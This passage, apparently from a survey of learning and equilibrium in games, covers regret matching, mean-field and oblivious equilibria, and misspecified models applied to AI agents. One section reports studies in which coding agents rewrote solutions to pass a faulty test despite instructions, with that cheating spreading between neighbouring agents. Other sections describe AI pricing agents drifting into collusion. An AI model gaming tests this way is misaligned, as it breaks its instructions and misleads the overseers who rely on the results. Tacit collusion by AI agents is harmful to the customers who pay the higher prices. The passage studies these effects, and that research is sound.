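Take the two firms choosing file formats, which each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Suppose *μ* is 5, firm 1 starts with A and firm 2 starts with B.

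| Round | Firm 1, firm 2 | Firm 1's regret | Firm 1's chance of switching | Firm 2's regret | Firm 2's chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | A, A | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

After round 1, firm 1 would have earned 1 more with B, and firm 2 would have earned 2 more with A. In this run neither switches, so the averages are unchanged after round 2. In round 3, firm 2 happens to switch to A. Over the three rounds, firm 1 would have gained a total of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 by playing B instead of A. Firm 2 has chosen A only once, and it would have earned 2 less with B that time. Neither firm has any regret left, so both play A from then on.

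The chance of staying put matters because if both firms switched whenever they felt regret, they would alternate between A, B and B, A forever, earning nothing.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses regret matching, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. This predicts play less precisely than a Nash equilibrium would, because the set can be large and the frequencies may keep drifting within it. The shared history of play links the players' choices, so they don't need a referee. In a 2003 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", that coordination must appear either in the equilibrium concept or in the process that leads to it.

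Players can reach equilibrium with even less information. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, players know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received. They don't know how many other players there are, or whether there are any. They estimate what another action would have earned from the rounds in which they tried it, and every limit of their long-run frequencies of play is still a correlated equilibrium.

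Like fictitious play, regret matching does not account for how opponents such as tit-for-tat respond to its moves, because it assumes their past moves would have been the same whatever it had played. If both players use it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they end up in mutual defection, the only correlated equilibrium of the one-round game.

### Games where ignorance does little harm

The duopoly is easy for uncoupled players because it is a potential game, in which one function tracks every player's incentives. Here the function is

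*P* = 120(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − *q*₁*q*₂.

When either firm changes its output, *P* changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. With outputs of 60 and 30, *P* is 4,500. Firm 1 cuts its output to 45 and gains 225, raising *P* to 4,725. Firm 2 then expands to 37.5 and gains 56.25, raising *P* to 4,781.25. Because every change that increases a firm's own profit also increases *P*, the firms can't return to an earlier pair of outputs, even if neither knows that *P* exists. *P* peaks at 4,800, when both firms produce 40.

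Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are the other classic case. Suppose Rowena and Colin each show a coin, and Colin pays Rowena 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise. If Rowena shows heads a quarter of the time, she averages ¾ whether Colin shows heads (¼ × 3) or tails (¾ × 1). To work out this strategy, she needs to know the payoffs but not how Colin thinks. Colin can hold her to ¾ by also showing heads a quarter of the time. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that every finite game of this type has such a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can keep them from exceeding.

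She can also learn to secure the value. In one variant of regret matching, a player picks each action with probability proportional to her regret for not having played it in every past round. Hart and Mas-Colell show that, in the long run, this player does at least as well as she would have with any fixed action, however her opponent behaves. Whatever the frequencies of Colin's heads and tails, some fixed action earns Rowena at least ¾ on average, by the definition of the value. So in the long run she averages at least ¾. If Colin learns in the same way, her average converges to ¾.

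Poker programs made this idea famous. In 2015 a University of Alberta team announced that it had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em by having a program play against itself an enormous number of times, using a descendant of regret matching. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at the no-limit version with a strategy it had computed mainly through self-play, without studying how the professionals played.

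Against a weak opponent, playing safe earns less than exploiting the opponent's mistakes. If Colin always shows heads, Rowena's safe mixture still earns ¾, but she would earn 3 by always showing heads too. The guarantee also doesn't extend to games with more players or partly shared interests, where a player who secures a minimum may miss out on much of the available value.

Hart and Mas-Colell add that players can get information about one another's payoffs from a restriction to a special family of games. In a zero-sum game, for example, Colin's payoffs are Rowena's with the signs reversed. Uncoupled players do well in zero-sum games partly because each player's own payoffs determine the other's.

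### Learners that forecast one another

A more ambitious learner tries to predict its opponent's whole strategy, a rule that gives a move for every possible history. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such players in 1993. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its beliefs. The opponent's moves may keep changing as it learns, but the rule that produces them is fixed from the start, so the player has something stable to learn.

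Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires a "grain of truth", meaning that players must not assign probability zero to anything that can actually happen. Their beliefs then become accurate along the path of play, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks its opponent is equally likely to always defect or to play tit-for-tat, but the opponent actually alternates between cooperation and defection. Both cooperate in the first round, so the player becomes certain of tit-for-tat and cooperates again. The opponent then defects. The player had assigned this probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update on such an event.

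John Nachbar showed in 1997 that having players consider more strategies, the obvious remedy, can recreate the problem it is meant to solve. Roughly, the best response to a wide range of patterns is a strategy that detects and exploits all of them, and that strategy may be more complicated than any pattern on the list. If the opponent considers only the same patterns, it has ruled out the strategy the player uses. Adding the new strategy to both lists creates a new best response, and the problem returns. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes how Thomas Norman eased this conflict in 2022 by requiring players to predict and respond well only along the path that play takes. Players still fail to do both in a class of adversarial games that includes matching pennies, where a player who commits to one side loses to an opponent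 who responds. The class also includes Jordan's game, where if player 1 commits to heads, player 3 chooses tails and player 2 chooses heads, so player 1 matches its target.

Kang applies this line of work to agents built on large language models. Such agents tend to choose with some randomness, so Kang assumes that they draw one hypothesis about the opponent from their current beliefs and play a best response to it. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss from relying on a single draw is at most the chance that two independent draws would disagree. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis and gives the rest to another loses at most 0.18. As beliefs concentrate on the truth, the loss disappears. Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game, if

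- the game is outside the adversarial class,
- everyone sees all past moves,
- each agent considers a finite menu of strategies that includes the one its opponent is really using, and
- experience eventually singles out that strategy, or others that would call for the same response.

In the experiments, copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played each other in five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a contest over price promotions. Kang compared three procedures: choosing a move directly with the model's reasoning switched off, predicting the opponent's next move before choosing, and the full method of sampling an opponent strategy and planning against it. The scores cover rounds 190 to 200 and are averaged over 20 trials.

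When any move consistent with some equilibrium counted as a success, all three methods scored 100 per cent in every game, except for direct choice, which scored zero in a market with hidden product quality. This was an easy test, because mutual defection and mutual cooperation both counted in the prisoner's dilemma. Kang then described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect that the opponent might well follow it. The full method kept to the pattern at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every game, and the other two scored zero. When agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the full method scored between 73 and 79 per cent, and the other two scored at most 15 per cent.

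This is good evidence that planning against an opponent's whole strategy can sustain cooperation when predicting only its next move does not. It is much weaker evidence for Kang's broader claim that off-the-shelf agents will find equilibria unaided. The model only had to pick the opponent's strategy from a short list. A separate routine then simulated the possible replies and chose the best one. Both players also had the same list, so the grain of truth was built in. Agents from two companies that had never seen each other's lists would not have that guarantee.

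## Agents that respond only to the average of all others

Planning against an opponent's whole strategy, as Kang's agents did, is feasible with one opponent and a short list of strategies. A driver crossing a city faces hundreds of thousands of other drivers, but she has little reason to study any of them because only the total traffic on each road affects her journey. If the daily variations in other drivers' choices cancel out, that total will be much the same every weekday. Economists and engineers have developed a family of equilibria in which each agent responds only to the average of all others. The averaging works if no single participant matters much and participants vary independently, but independence is doubtful for AI agents that run on the same model.

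### Two conditions

In these models each agent has a state, such as the quality of a firm's product or the security of a computer, which changes with the agent's actions and with luck. The population state records the share of agents in each state. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, define a mean-field equilibrium by two conditions:

- Each agent's strategy is the best one available if the population state never changes.
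- If everyone uses that strategy, it keeps the population in the state that the agents assumed.

An agent's strategy then depends only on its own state, since a population state that never changes brings no news.

Suppose that in a very large industry a firm with a superior product earns an extra 12 − 8*f* a month, where *f* is the share of firms that have one. Each month a firm chooses its probability *e* of having a superior product, at a cost of 8*e*². If it takes *f* as fixed, its best choice is

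*e* = (12 − 8*f*)/16.

Firms that expect no superior products choose 0.75, and three quarters of them then have one, so their expectation was wrong. Only at *f* = 0.5 do both conditions hold: firms that expect half the industry to have superior products choose a probability of one half. No firm needs to know what the others pay or want. (In most such models a product stays good or bad for some time, so firms also have to plan ahead.)

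Mean-field equilibrium assumes an infinite population. Oblivious equilibrium is the version for finitely many firms, which Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005) presented in *Oblivious Equilibrium* as a mean-field approximation. Each firm responds only to its own state and the industry's long-run average. This is an approximation because the actual average moves a little in a finite industry. New firms can enter at a fixed cost, and in equilibrium they expect only to break even.

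An oblivious equilibrium approximates a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a firm's decisions can depend on the current state of every competitor. With 20 firms and 40 possible states each, a decision rule in a Markov perfect equilibrium has to cover quadrillions of industry states, while an oblivious firm's rule needs only 40 entries, one for each of its own possible states.

### Computing the equilibrium and learning it

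Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2007), in *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, give an algorithm that searches for the right rate of entry and, for each rate it tries, the right strategy:

1. Take the lowest and highest rates of entry that are possible, and try the rate halfway between them.
2. Guess a strategy, and calculate the long-run average industry that would result if every firm used it.
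3. Find the best strategy for a single firm that faces this average industry forever.
4. Move the guess part of the way towards that strategy, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until it stops changing.
5. Compare the value of entering with its cost. If entering is worth more than it costs, try a higher rate of entry. If it is worth less, try a lower one. Stop when the two are equal.

The algorithm reaches equilibrium faster if step 4 moves only part of the way to the best response. In the example above, a full move halves the distance from equilibrium each time, while a half move cuts it to a quarter. Weintraub and colleagues had no proof that the algorithm always finishes, but in their experiments it finished in under 30 seconds.

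This is a tool for an analyst. Real firms would hardly calculate the long-run consequences of a strategy that they had all just adopted. Adlakha and Johari therefore propose a simpler process, which they call myopic learning dynamics:

1. Every agent starts in the lowest state.
2. Each agent observes the current population state and assumes that it will last forever.
3. It works out its best strategy on that assumption, and takes the action that the strategy prescribes for today.
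4. Everyone's state changes, and the agents go back to step 2.

As with Cournot's firms, the agents' assumption is false until they reach equilibrium. Adlakha and Johari prove that they do reach it, given some continuity, in games with complementarities, where an agent gains more from raising its own state when the others' states are higher. Computer security can work like this, because protecting one machine achieves more when attackers can't get in through its neighbours. If everyone starts in the lowest state, the population climbs steadily to the lowest of the equilibria in which agents in higher states take higher actions. If everyone starts in the highest state, it descends to the highest of them. When there are several such equilibria, the starting point therefore affects which one the population reaches, as it did for the firms choosing file formats.

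The theorem requires complementarity, so it doesn't apply to the product example, where a firm gains less from a superior product when other firms have them. The process converges there anyway because firms respond mildly. If the cost falls from 8*e*² to 3*e*², firms respond more sharply, and the share with superior products alternates between 1 and ⅔ forever and never settles at the equilibrium of 6/7.

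In *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Game* (2019), Agarwal, Aggarwal and colleagues adapt the method for agents that don't know how their actions affect their own state. Each agent begins an episode by drawing one hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs, plans as if that hypothesis were true, and then updates its beliefs based on what happened. Kang's agents draw hypotheses about an opponent's strategy in much the same way, but these agents consider the others only as a distribution of actions, which everyone knows. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies converge to a mean-field equilibrium. They acknowledge earlier evidence that an agent does better if it learns the others' joint actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their proof relies on existing results on myopic learning for the convergence of the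 population's actions, so it gives little reason to expect convergence in games without complementarities.

### When firms can safely ignore individual rivals

One test of the approximation is how much a single firm could gain by tracking all its competitors when every other firm is oblivious. Weintraub and colleagues proved in 2008 that this expected gain shrinks to zero as the market grows, if the distribution of firm sizes has a "light tail". Because the gain is averaged over the conditions that the industry usually meets, oblivious firms may still decide badly in rare conditions.

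To define a light tail, let *g*(*x*) be the largest proportional change in any firm's profit that could follow from a small change in the fraction of firms at quality level *x*. Pick a firm at random and call its quality *X*. The tail is light if *g* is always finite and, for any small number *ε*, there is a quality level *z* such that

E[*g*(*X*) × 1{*X* > *z*}] ≤ *ε* in markets of every size.

The term 1{*X* > *z*} equals 1 for firms above *z* and 0 for the rest, so the expression measures the influence of the top firms alone. Firms large enough to affect everyone else must be so rare that this influence is negligible.

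Having many firms doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each firm's output varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. With 1,000 equal firms, total output varies by about 0.3 per cent, which a competitor can ignore. If one firm has half the market and 1,000 small firms share the rest, total output varies by 5 per cent, almost entirely because of the large firm. An oblivious firm would miss most of this variation. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010), in *Industry Dynamics*, connect this to the economist Xavier Gabaix's finding that movements in the 100 largest American firms appear to explain a third of the variation in the country's output.

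The light-tail condition applies to the equilibrium, so an analyst can check it only after solving the model. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, looked for conditions on the model itself. In their examples, the approximation is sound if growth brings diminishing returns, so that each improvement in quality or experience adds less than the last. If returns increase, a few firms are likely to dominate, and the approximation may be poor. There may even be no equilibrium, because firms have an incentive to grow without limit. The approximation may therefore be a poor fit for the AI industry if a lead in development makes further progress easier.

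A theorem about ever larger markets doesn't tell an economist whether an industry of 60 firms is large enough. Weintraub and colleagues supply a bound on the error for any particular case:

possible gain from tracking rivals ≤ 2/(1 − *β*) × E[*Δ*].

Here *β* is the weight that firms put on next period's profit relative to this period's, and *Δ* is the largest gap, across firms of every quality, between a firm's profit in the actual industry and its profit in the average one. If that gap averages 1 per cent of a firm's typical profit, the firm can't gain more than 2 per cent of its long-run profit by tracking its rivals. An economist can estimate the bound by simulating the oblivious equilibrium, without solving the harder model in which firms track their rivals.

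The approximation was often good with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. The number of firms required varied so widely because accuracy depended on the nature of the competition as well as on concentration.

Weintraub and colleagues thought a major contribution of oblivious equilibrium would be as a starting point for better approximations, and later work has supported this. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes two extensions. In a 2015 model by Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub, every firm tracks its own state and those of the few dominant firms. In a 2017 model by Ifrach and Weintraub, firms track summary figures, such as the number of active firms and their total capacity. These figures help when a whole market has grown or declined. A shrinking city may have many more firms than a growing city with the same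 demand today, and a firm that knows only the long-run average would miss the difference. Summary figures can still be misleading, because two industries with the same totals may have different futures.

These extensions give firms better information about what their rivals are doing. A firm can track a dominant rival's size, and even forecast it from past patterns, without representing how the rival decides. The extended models can therefore still serve as baselines in which firms do not model one another.

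### Punishment in large groups

A large finite group can behave differently from the infinite population used to approximate it, even if each agent barely affects the average. Suppose many players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, each making one move per round against all the others and earning the average payoff. Everyone cooperates until someone defects, and then everyone defects forever. A player who cooperates earns 3 every round, while one who defects earns 5 once and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if the players value the next round at least half as much as the current one. The calculation is the same for ten players as for ten million, as long as they can all see a single defection.

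In an infinite population, one defector leaves the share of cooperators at exactly 100 per cent. Nobody can detect the defection, so nobody punishes it, and every player does best to defect. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in every finite group but not in the infinite limit.

Economists have reconciled the two cases by assuming that players see one another's actions imperfectly. If 10,000 players know the share of cooperators only to within a percentage point, they can't detect a single defection, just as they couldn't in an infinite population. Weintraub and colleagues avoid most of the problem by letting strategies depend only on current conditions that affect profits, so firms can't punish one another for past play alone. They note that some collusion could survive this restriction, since firms might stay small for fear of setting off a costly round of investment. Oblivious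 equilibrium can't represent that threat, which concerns conditions that never arise in normal play, so in effect it selects equilibria without collusion.

A mean-field baseline may therefore understate how much software agents can cooperate or collude. Drivers rarely know who caused a traffic jam, but a platform can log every agent's actions. If the agents can read the log, even a very large group may be able to sustain punishments that the infinite model rules out.

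### Copies of one model

Averaging also requires agents to vary independently. Suppose *N* agents each act with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The variance of the share that acts is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 10,000 independent agents and *p* = ½, the standard deviation of the share is 0.005, so the share almost always lies between 49 and 51 per cent. If the correlation between agents is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.158, the same as for ten independent agents. A service with room for 60 per cent of the agents would practically never be overloaded if they were independent, but with this correlation it would be overloaded about a quarter of the time, assuming the share roughly follows a bell curve.

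Adding agents barely reduces the variance when their behavior is correlated. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, splits the variance into a part that vanishes as the population grows and a part that remains. In the example above, the remaining part alone gives a standard deviation of 0.158. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain why language-model agents overloaded a shared resource more often than agents choosing independently at random. The original theorem on oblivious equilibrium assumes that random shocks hit each firm independently, which rules out this kind of correlation. Weintraub and colleagues later allowed for shocks common to the whole industry, but an analyst has to know what the common shock is to include it.

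*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. In its experiment, 50 copies of a small GPT model chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. The trip takes 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes on a road chosen by *n* copies. With an even split, every trip takes 60 minutes and nobody can gain by switching. Independent coin flips would give an average of 60.8 minutes. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.1 would raise that to 64.7.

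| What the agents were told each day | Average journey |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond their own recent journeys | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same, with a warning that many others may switch to it | 95 minutes |

With no report, the agents behaved much like myopic learners in a game without complementarities. In one run, the random split on the first day was 21 to 29, and the split on the second day was 29 to 21. On the third day, all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which left 2 on one road and 48 on the other. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every morning.

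The warning produced a different failure, in which about 96 per cent of the agents settled on one road and stayed there, apparently because each expected the others to rush to the empty one. With 47 agents on the crowded road, each took 95 minutes, and any one of them could have cut that to 26 if it alone had switched. The pattern persisted when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 days.

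Every prompt told these agents to consider how others might react, so they took one another into account, but their crude idea of what the other drivers would do was wrong. The share taking the emptier road stayed close to 4 per cent, so an observer who knew how this model responds to the warning could have forecast the traffic well. Although the average was stable, both conditions for a mean-field equilibrium failed. The agents seem to have expected a different population state from the one they produced, and their choices were far from the best response to the actual one.

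Ezaki and colleagues also found that journeys were shorter when agents received different information. In groups of 20 copies, the average journey took 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the rest got yesterday's times, 71 when none got the warning, and 95 when all did. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an equal split between the roads, even with the warning. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

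The result depends on the model. Copies of Claude Haiku and of Gemini shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road, and neither did copies of the GPT model when its reasoning was switched on. A designer therefore can't assume either that copies will herd like this or that their choices will average out, and has to test them as a population.

### Behaviour that spreads between neighbours

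Agents can also become correlated by watching one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and agents could report the fault instead. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test.

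Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, almost all running one OpenAI model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those with none.

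Apart from the planted cheater, cheating neighbours weren't assigned at random, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent may overstate the effect of exposure. Some agents also cheated without seeing anyone else do it. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when they saw no submissions. Vaid's tests that changed only the number of cheats on display are better evidence that exposure itself matters. Showing the same model one cheat that the system had accepted raised its rate of cheating from 44 to 96 per cent.

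In a network like this, agents respond to whether their neighbours cheat, which the population average leaves out. Suppose 11 per cent of agents are cheating. If they are scattered at random, about half of all agents have at least one cheating neighbour, and Vaid's two rates imply that roughly 23 per cent will cheat in the next round. If the cheaters are clustered together, only about a fifth of agents have a cheating neighbour, and the forecast falls to 10 per cent. A mean-field model would treat the two networks as identical. In Vaid's experiment, cheating was also more common in networks with random links (34 per cent) than in clustered ones (26 per cent), but the experiment was too small to establish the difference.

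Cheating doesn't always spread this way. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In Vaid's smaller tests of other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Imitation is harder to distinguish from a shared disposition outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case where bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some may have picked up only a justification for what they were doing anyway. Cutting the links between agents would stop imitation, but not a tendency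 that every copy had from the start.

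## Agents that leave their rivals out of their picture of the world

The agents that Ezaki and colleagues put on two roads took one another into account, though most predicted the others' choices wrongly. Other agents leave their rivals out entirely. For example, a hotel's pricing software may estimate how bookings depend on the hotel's own price without including the hotel across the street. Its estimates can still fit its records well, because the rival influenced the bookings in those records. Such agents can reach the competitive outcome, the collusive one or something else, depending largely on which data they happen to collect.

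### Beliefs that nobody tests

Self-confirming equilibrium is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything it observes. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently, since it never sees that. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term in 1993.

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each defects in the first round and afterwards copies the other's last move, but each wrongly believes that the other will always defect. Both then defect forever, and nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. A player who started cooperating would get 0 instead of 1 for one round, and then 3 in every later round if it kept cooperating. Neither player tries this, because each expects to get 0 every time it cooperates. If the players care enough about later rounds, their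 strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* applies the idea to firms that let AI agents choose their strategies. Each agent has a finite set of business models, possibly trillions of them, and a finite set of theories about what each would lead to. It picks the business model it expects to do best, observes the result and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It never learns what another choice would have earned. Such a market eventually gets arbitrarily close to a self-confirming equilibrium. The proof assumes that one of each agent's theories correctly predicts what the agent will actually observe. This is a strong assumption, much like Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth.

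In the paper's example, two firms face a price of 100 minus their total output and a cost of 10 per unit. Each can produce 22.5 (half the monopoly output), 30 (the Cournot output) or 45 (the competitive output). The price matches the formula 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes one of five other values at random. Both firms start with profit forecasts of 837 for producing 22.5, 778 for 30 and 534 for 45, so both choose 22.5. They earn about 959 on average, so their forecast for 22.5 rises, while the other two forecasts never change. A firm that switched to 30 alone would average about 1,080, but neither finds this out. Both keep producing the collusive output without making threats, exchanging messages or having any idea what the other wants.

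This result depends mostly on the starting forecasts. If both agents had started with a forecast of 850 for the middle output, they would have begun at 30 and earned about 882 on average. Barring bad luck early on, they would have stayed there. The example therefore shows that AI agents can fall into collusion this way, but not that they are likely to.

A manager can restart the learning by adding a new business model to the catalogue. The paper assumes that only people can do this, although an AI agent that could extend its own catalogue would have the same effect. A manager whose firm already earns collusive profits may prefer not to restart the learning. In the model, she never pays to search for a new business model if she thinks the disruption is at least as likely to end in fierce competition as in a return to collusion.

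### Two firms that each think they are alone

In 1975 the economist Alan Kirman studied two firms that, through ignorance or inertia, do not realise that demand for each firm's product depends on the other's actions. Each firm keeps re-estimating demand from its own results. *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004) recounts that these firms can settle away from the full-information equilibrium, at a point that can depend on where they start. Kirman later concluded that the agents' learning, in a sense, shapes the model itself.

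The same idea works in the duopoly where the price is 120 minus total output. Suppose each firm believes that

price = *a* − *b* × its own output,

plus some random noise. It fits this line to its past outputs and prices, then produces *a*/(2*b*), which would maximise its profit if the line were right. Now suppose both firms have settled at an average output of *q* and keep making small experiments around it. A fitted line passes through the average of the data, so 120 − 2*q* = *a* − *bq*. Since *q* = *a*/(2*b*), the right-hand side equals *bq*, which gives

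*q* = 120/(*b* + 2).

The slope *b* that each firm estimates depends on how the two firms' experiments are correlated. When firm 1 produces one more unit, the price falls by 1, and it falls further if firm 2 also produces more at the same time. If the experiments have equal variance and correlation *r*, firm 2's output is on average *r* units higher when firm 1's is one unit higher. Firm 1 attributes the whole fall in price to its own output, so it estimates *b* = 1 + *r*. Each firm therefore settles at an output of 120/(3 + *r*).

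| Correlation *r* | Estimated slope *b* | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 48 | 24 | 1,152 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 1,763 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |

With independent experiments, the firms reach the Cournot equilibrium. Firm 1's estimate of *a* is then 120 minus firm 2's average output, so firm 1 produces (120 − *q*₂)/2. This is Cournot's rule, and the firm follows it without knowing that it has a rival. With perfectly correlated experiments, each firm thinks its own sales depress the price twice as much as they do, so both produce less and reach the joint monopoly outcome. As *r* approaches −1, the firms' output changes nearly cancel out and the price hardly moves. Each firm concludes that it can sell as much as it likes at the going price, and total output approaches the price-taking result of 120.

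Firms can get stuck at the monopoly output very quickly. Suppose both try 20 units and then both try 50. They see prices of 80 and 20, fit the line 120 − 2*q*, and switch to 30 units. The price is then 60, as they predicted, so they have no reason to change. But each wrongly believes that producing 45 would bring the price down to 30. If only one firm did so, the price would be 45 and that firm would earn 2,025. If both did, the price would be 30, which would seem to confirm their mistaken belief.

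*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) finds a similar range of results for two sellers who set prices and estimate demand from their own prices and sales alone. Prices can converge to the Nash equilibrium or to the cooperative solution, depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand. In other cases there are many possible end points, and the starting conditions determine which one the sellers reach. Sellers can earn more this way than at the Nash equilibrium.

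Cooper and colleagues examined a conjecture from the pricing field that a model without competitors may still account for competition because its data come from a competitive market. In the duopoly, the conjecture holds if the firms experiment independently, because the rival's average output is then included in *a* and does not change *b*. It fails if the experiments are correlated, which could easily happen unintentionally, for example if the firms buy the same software or test prices on the same days.

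If just one firm randomised its experiments independently, *r* would fall to zero for both. That firm would gain at first, because it would discover that it could profitably expand. But its rival would discover the same thing, and if both had started at 30 units, each would end up earning 200 less than before. A firm that understood this might prefer not to randomise independently.

The outcome also depends on how firms learn. Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra (2012), in *Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules*, compared firms that fit lines to their data with firms that use gradient learning. The two rules can coexist in one market, but the mix strongly affects whether each converges.

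### The best fit within a wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general theory of agents with misspecified models, meaning pictures of the world that cannot be exactly right however the agent adjusts them. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and it believes only in the versions of its model that come closest to the truth. For a player with no private information, the distance between version *θ* and the truth is

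*K*(*θ*) = Σ *σ*(*x*) × E[ln(*Q*(*y* | *x*)/*Q*θ(*y* | *x*))].

Here *σ*(*x*) is how often the player takes action *x*, *Q* is the true probability of outcome *y* after that action, and *Q*θ is the probability under version *θ*. The sum runs over all the player's actions, and the expectation is over true outcomes. *K* is zero if version *θ* gives the true probabilities for every action the player takes. Actions the player never takes have no weight, so it may believe anything about them that its model allows. For a demand line with normally distributed noise, minimising *K* is equivalent to fitting the line by least squares.

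A player's beliefs can be wrong even about what it sees every day, which a self-confirming equilibrium does not allow. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 42 − 4 × price, or 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. But the monopolist only considers demand lines that have an intercept between 33 and 40 and fall by 3 to 3.5 per unit of price.

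If it always charged 2, its best-fitting line would be 40 − 3 × price, and it would switch to 10 because it would expect to earn 100 there. If it always charged 10, every best-fitting line would make 2 look more profitable. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. It then wrongly believes that the slope is 3⅓ and that both prices earn about 66.7.

A model can omit something important without being misspecified. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a government thinks that unemployment depends on inflation, when it depends on inflation the public did not expect. For any given public forecast, some version of the government's model fits the facts perfectly, so the government chooses the same policy as one that understands the economy. The two firms with independent experiments are in the same position. Their models leave out the rival, but the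 rival's average output is part of *a* and its experiments look like noise. Leaving a rival out does harm when the rival's behaviour is correlated with the agent's own and the agent mistakes that correlation for an effect of its actions.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming if every player's model can match the truth. If each player's best-fitting model also determines what would happen after every action, including unused ones, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. They also give a reason to expect Berk-Nash equilibria in practice. If players update by Bayes' rule, believe that their environment is stable and maximise their current payoff, any behaviour they settle into is a Berk-Nash equilibrium of a version of the game with small random changes to payoffs. Their behaviour may never settle, however, and the theory does not cover players who act to influence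 what their rivals do later.

### Coarse pictures of other players

Other agents model their rivals, but in simplified form. In a fully cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin described in 2005, each player correctly judges how often others take each action but ignores how those actions depend on what the others know. In Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based equilibrium, from the same year, a player groups situations into classes and expects others to behave in every situation as they do on average across its class. Esponda and Pouzo show that both are Berk-Nash equilibria in which players have particular misspecified models.

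Suppose half the cars in a used-car market are good and worth 100 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth 30. Owners of good cars won't take less than 90, and owners of bad ones won't take less than 40. A fully cursed buyer who can study every car and every asking price learns that the average car is worth 65 and that half of all owners will accept 40. She treats these facts as unrelated, so she expects an offer of 40 to gain her 25 half the time. But only owners of bad cars accept, so she loses 10 on every purchase.

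If she sorted cars into good and bad and learned how the owners of each kind behave, she would stop making the offer. She would also do better with less information. If she saw only the values of the cars she had bought, she would learn that they are worth 30 and stop offering 40.

### Mistakes that pay

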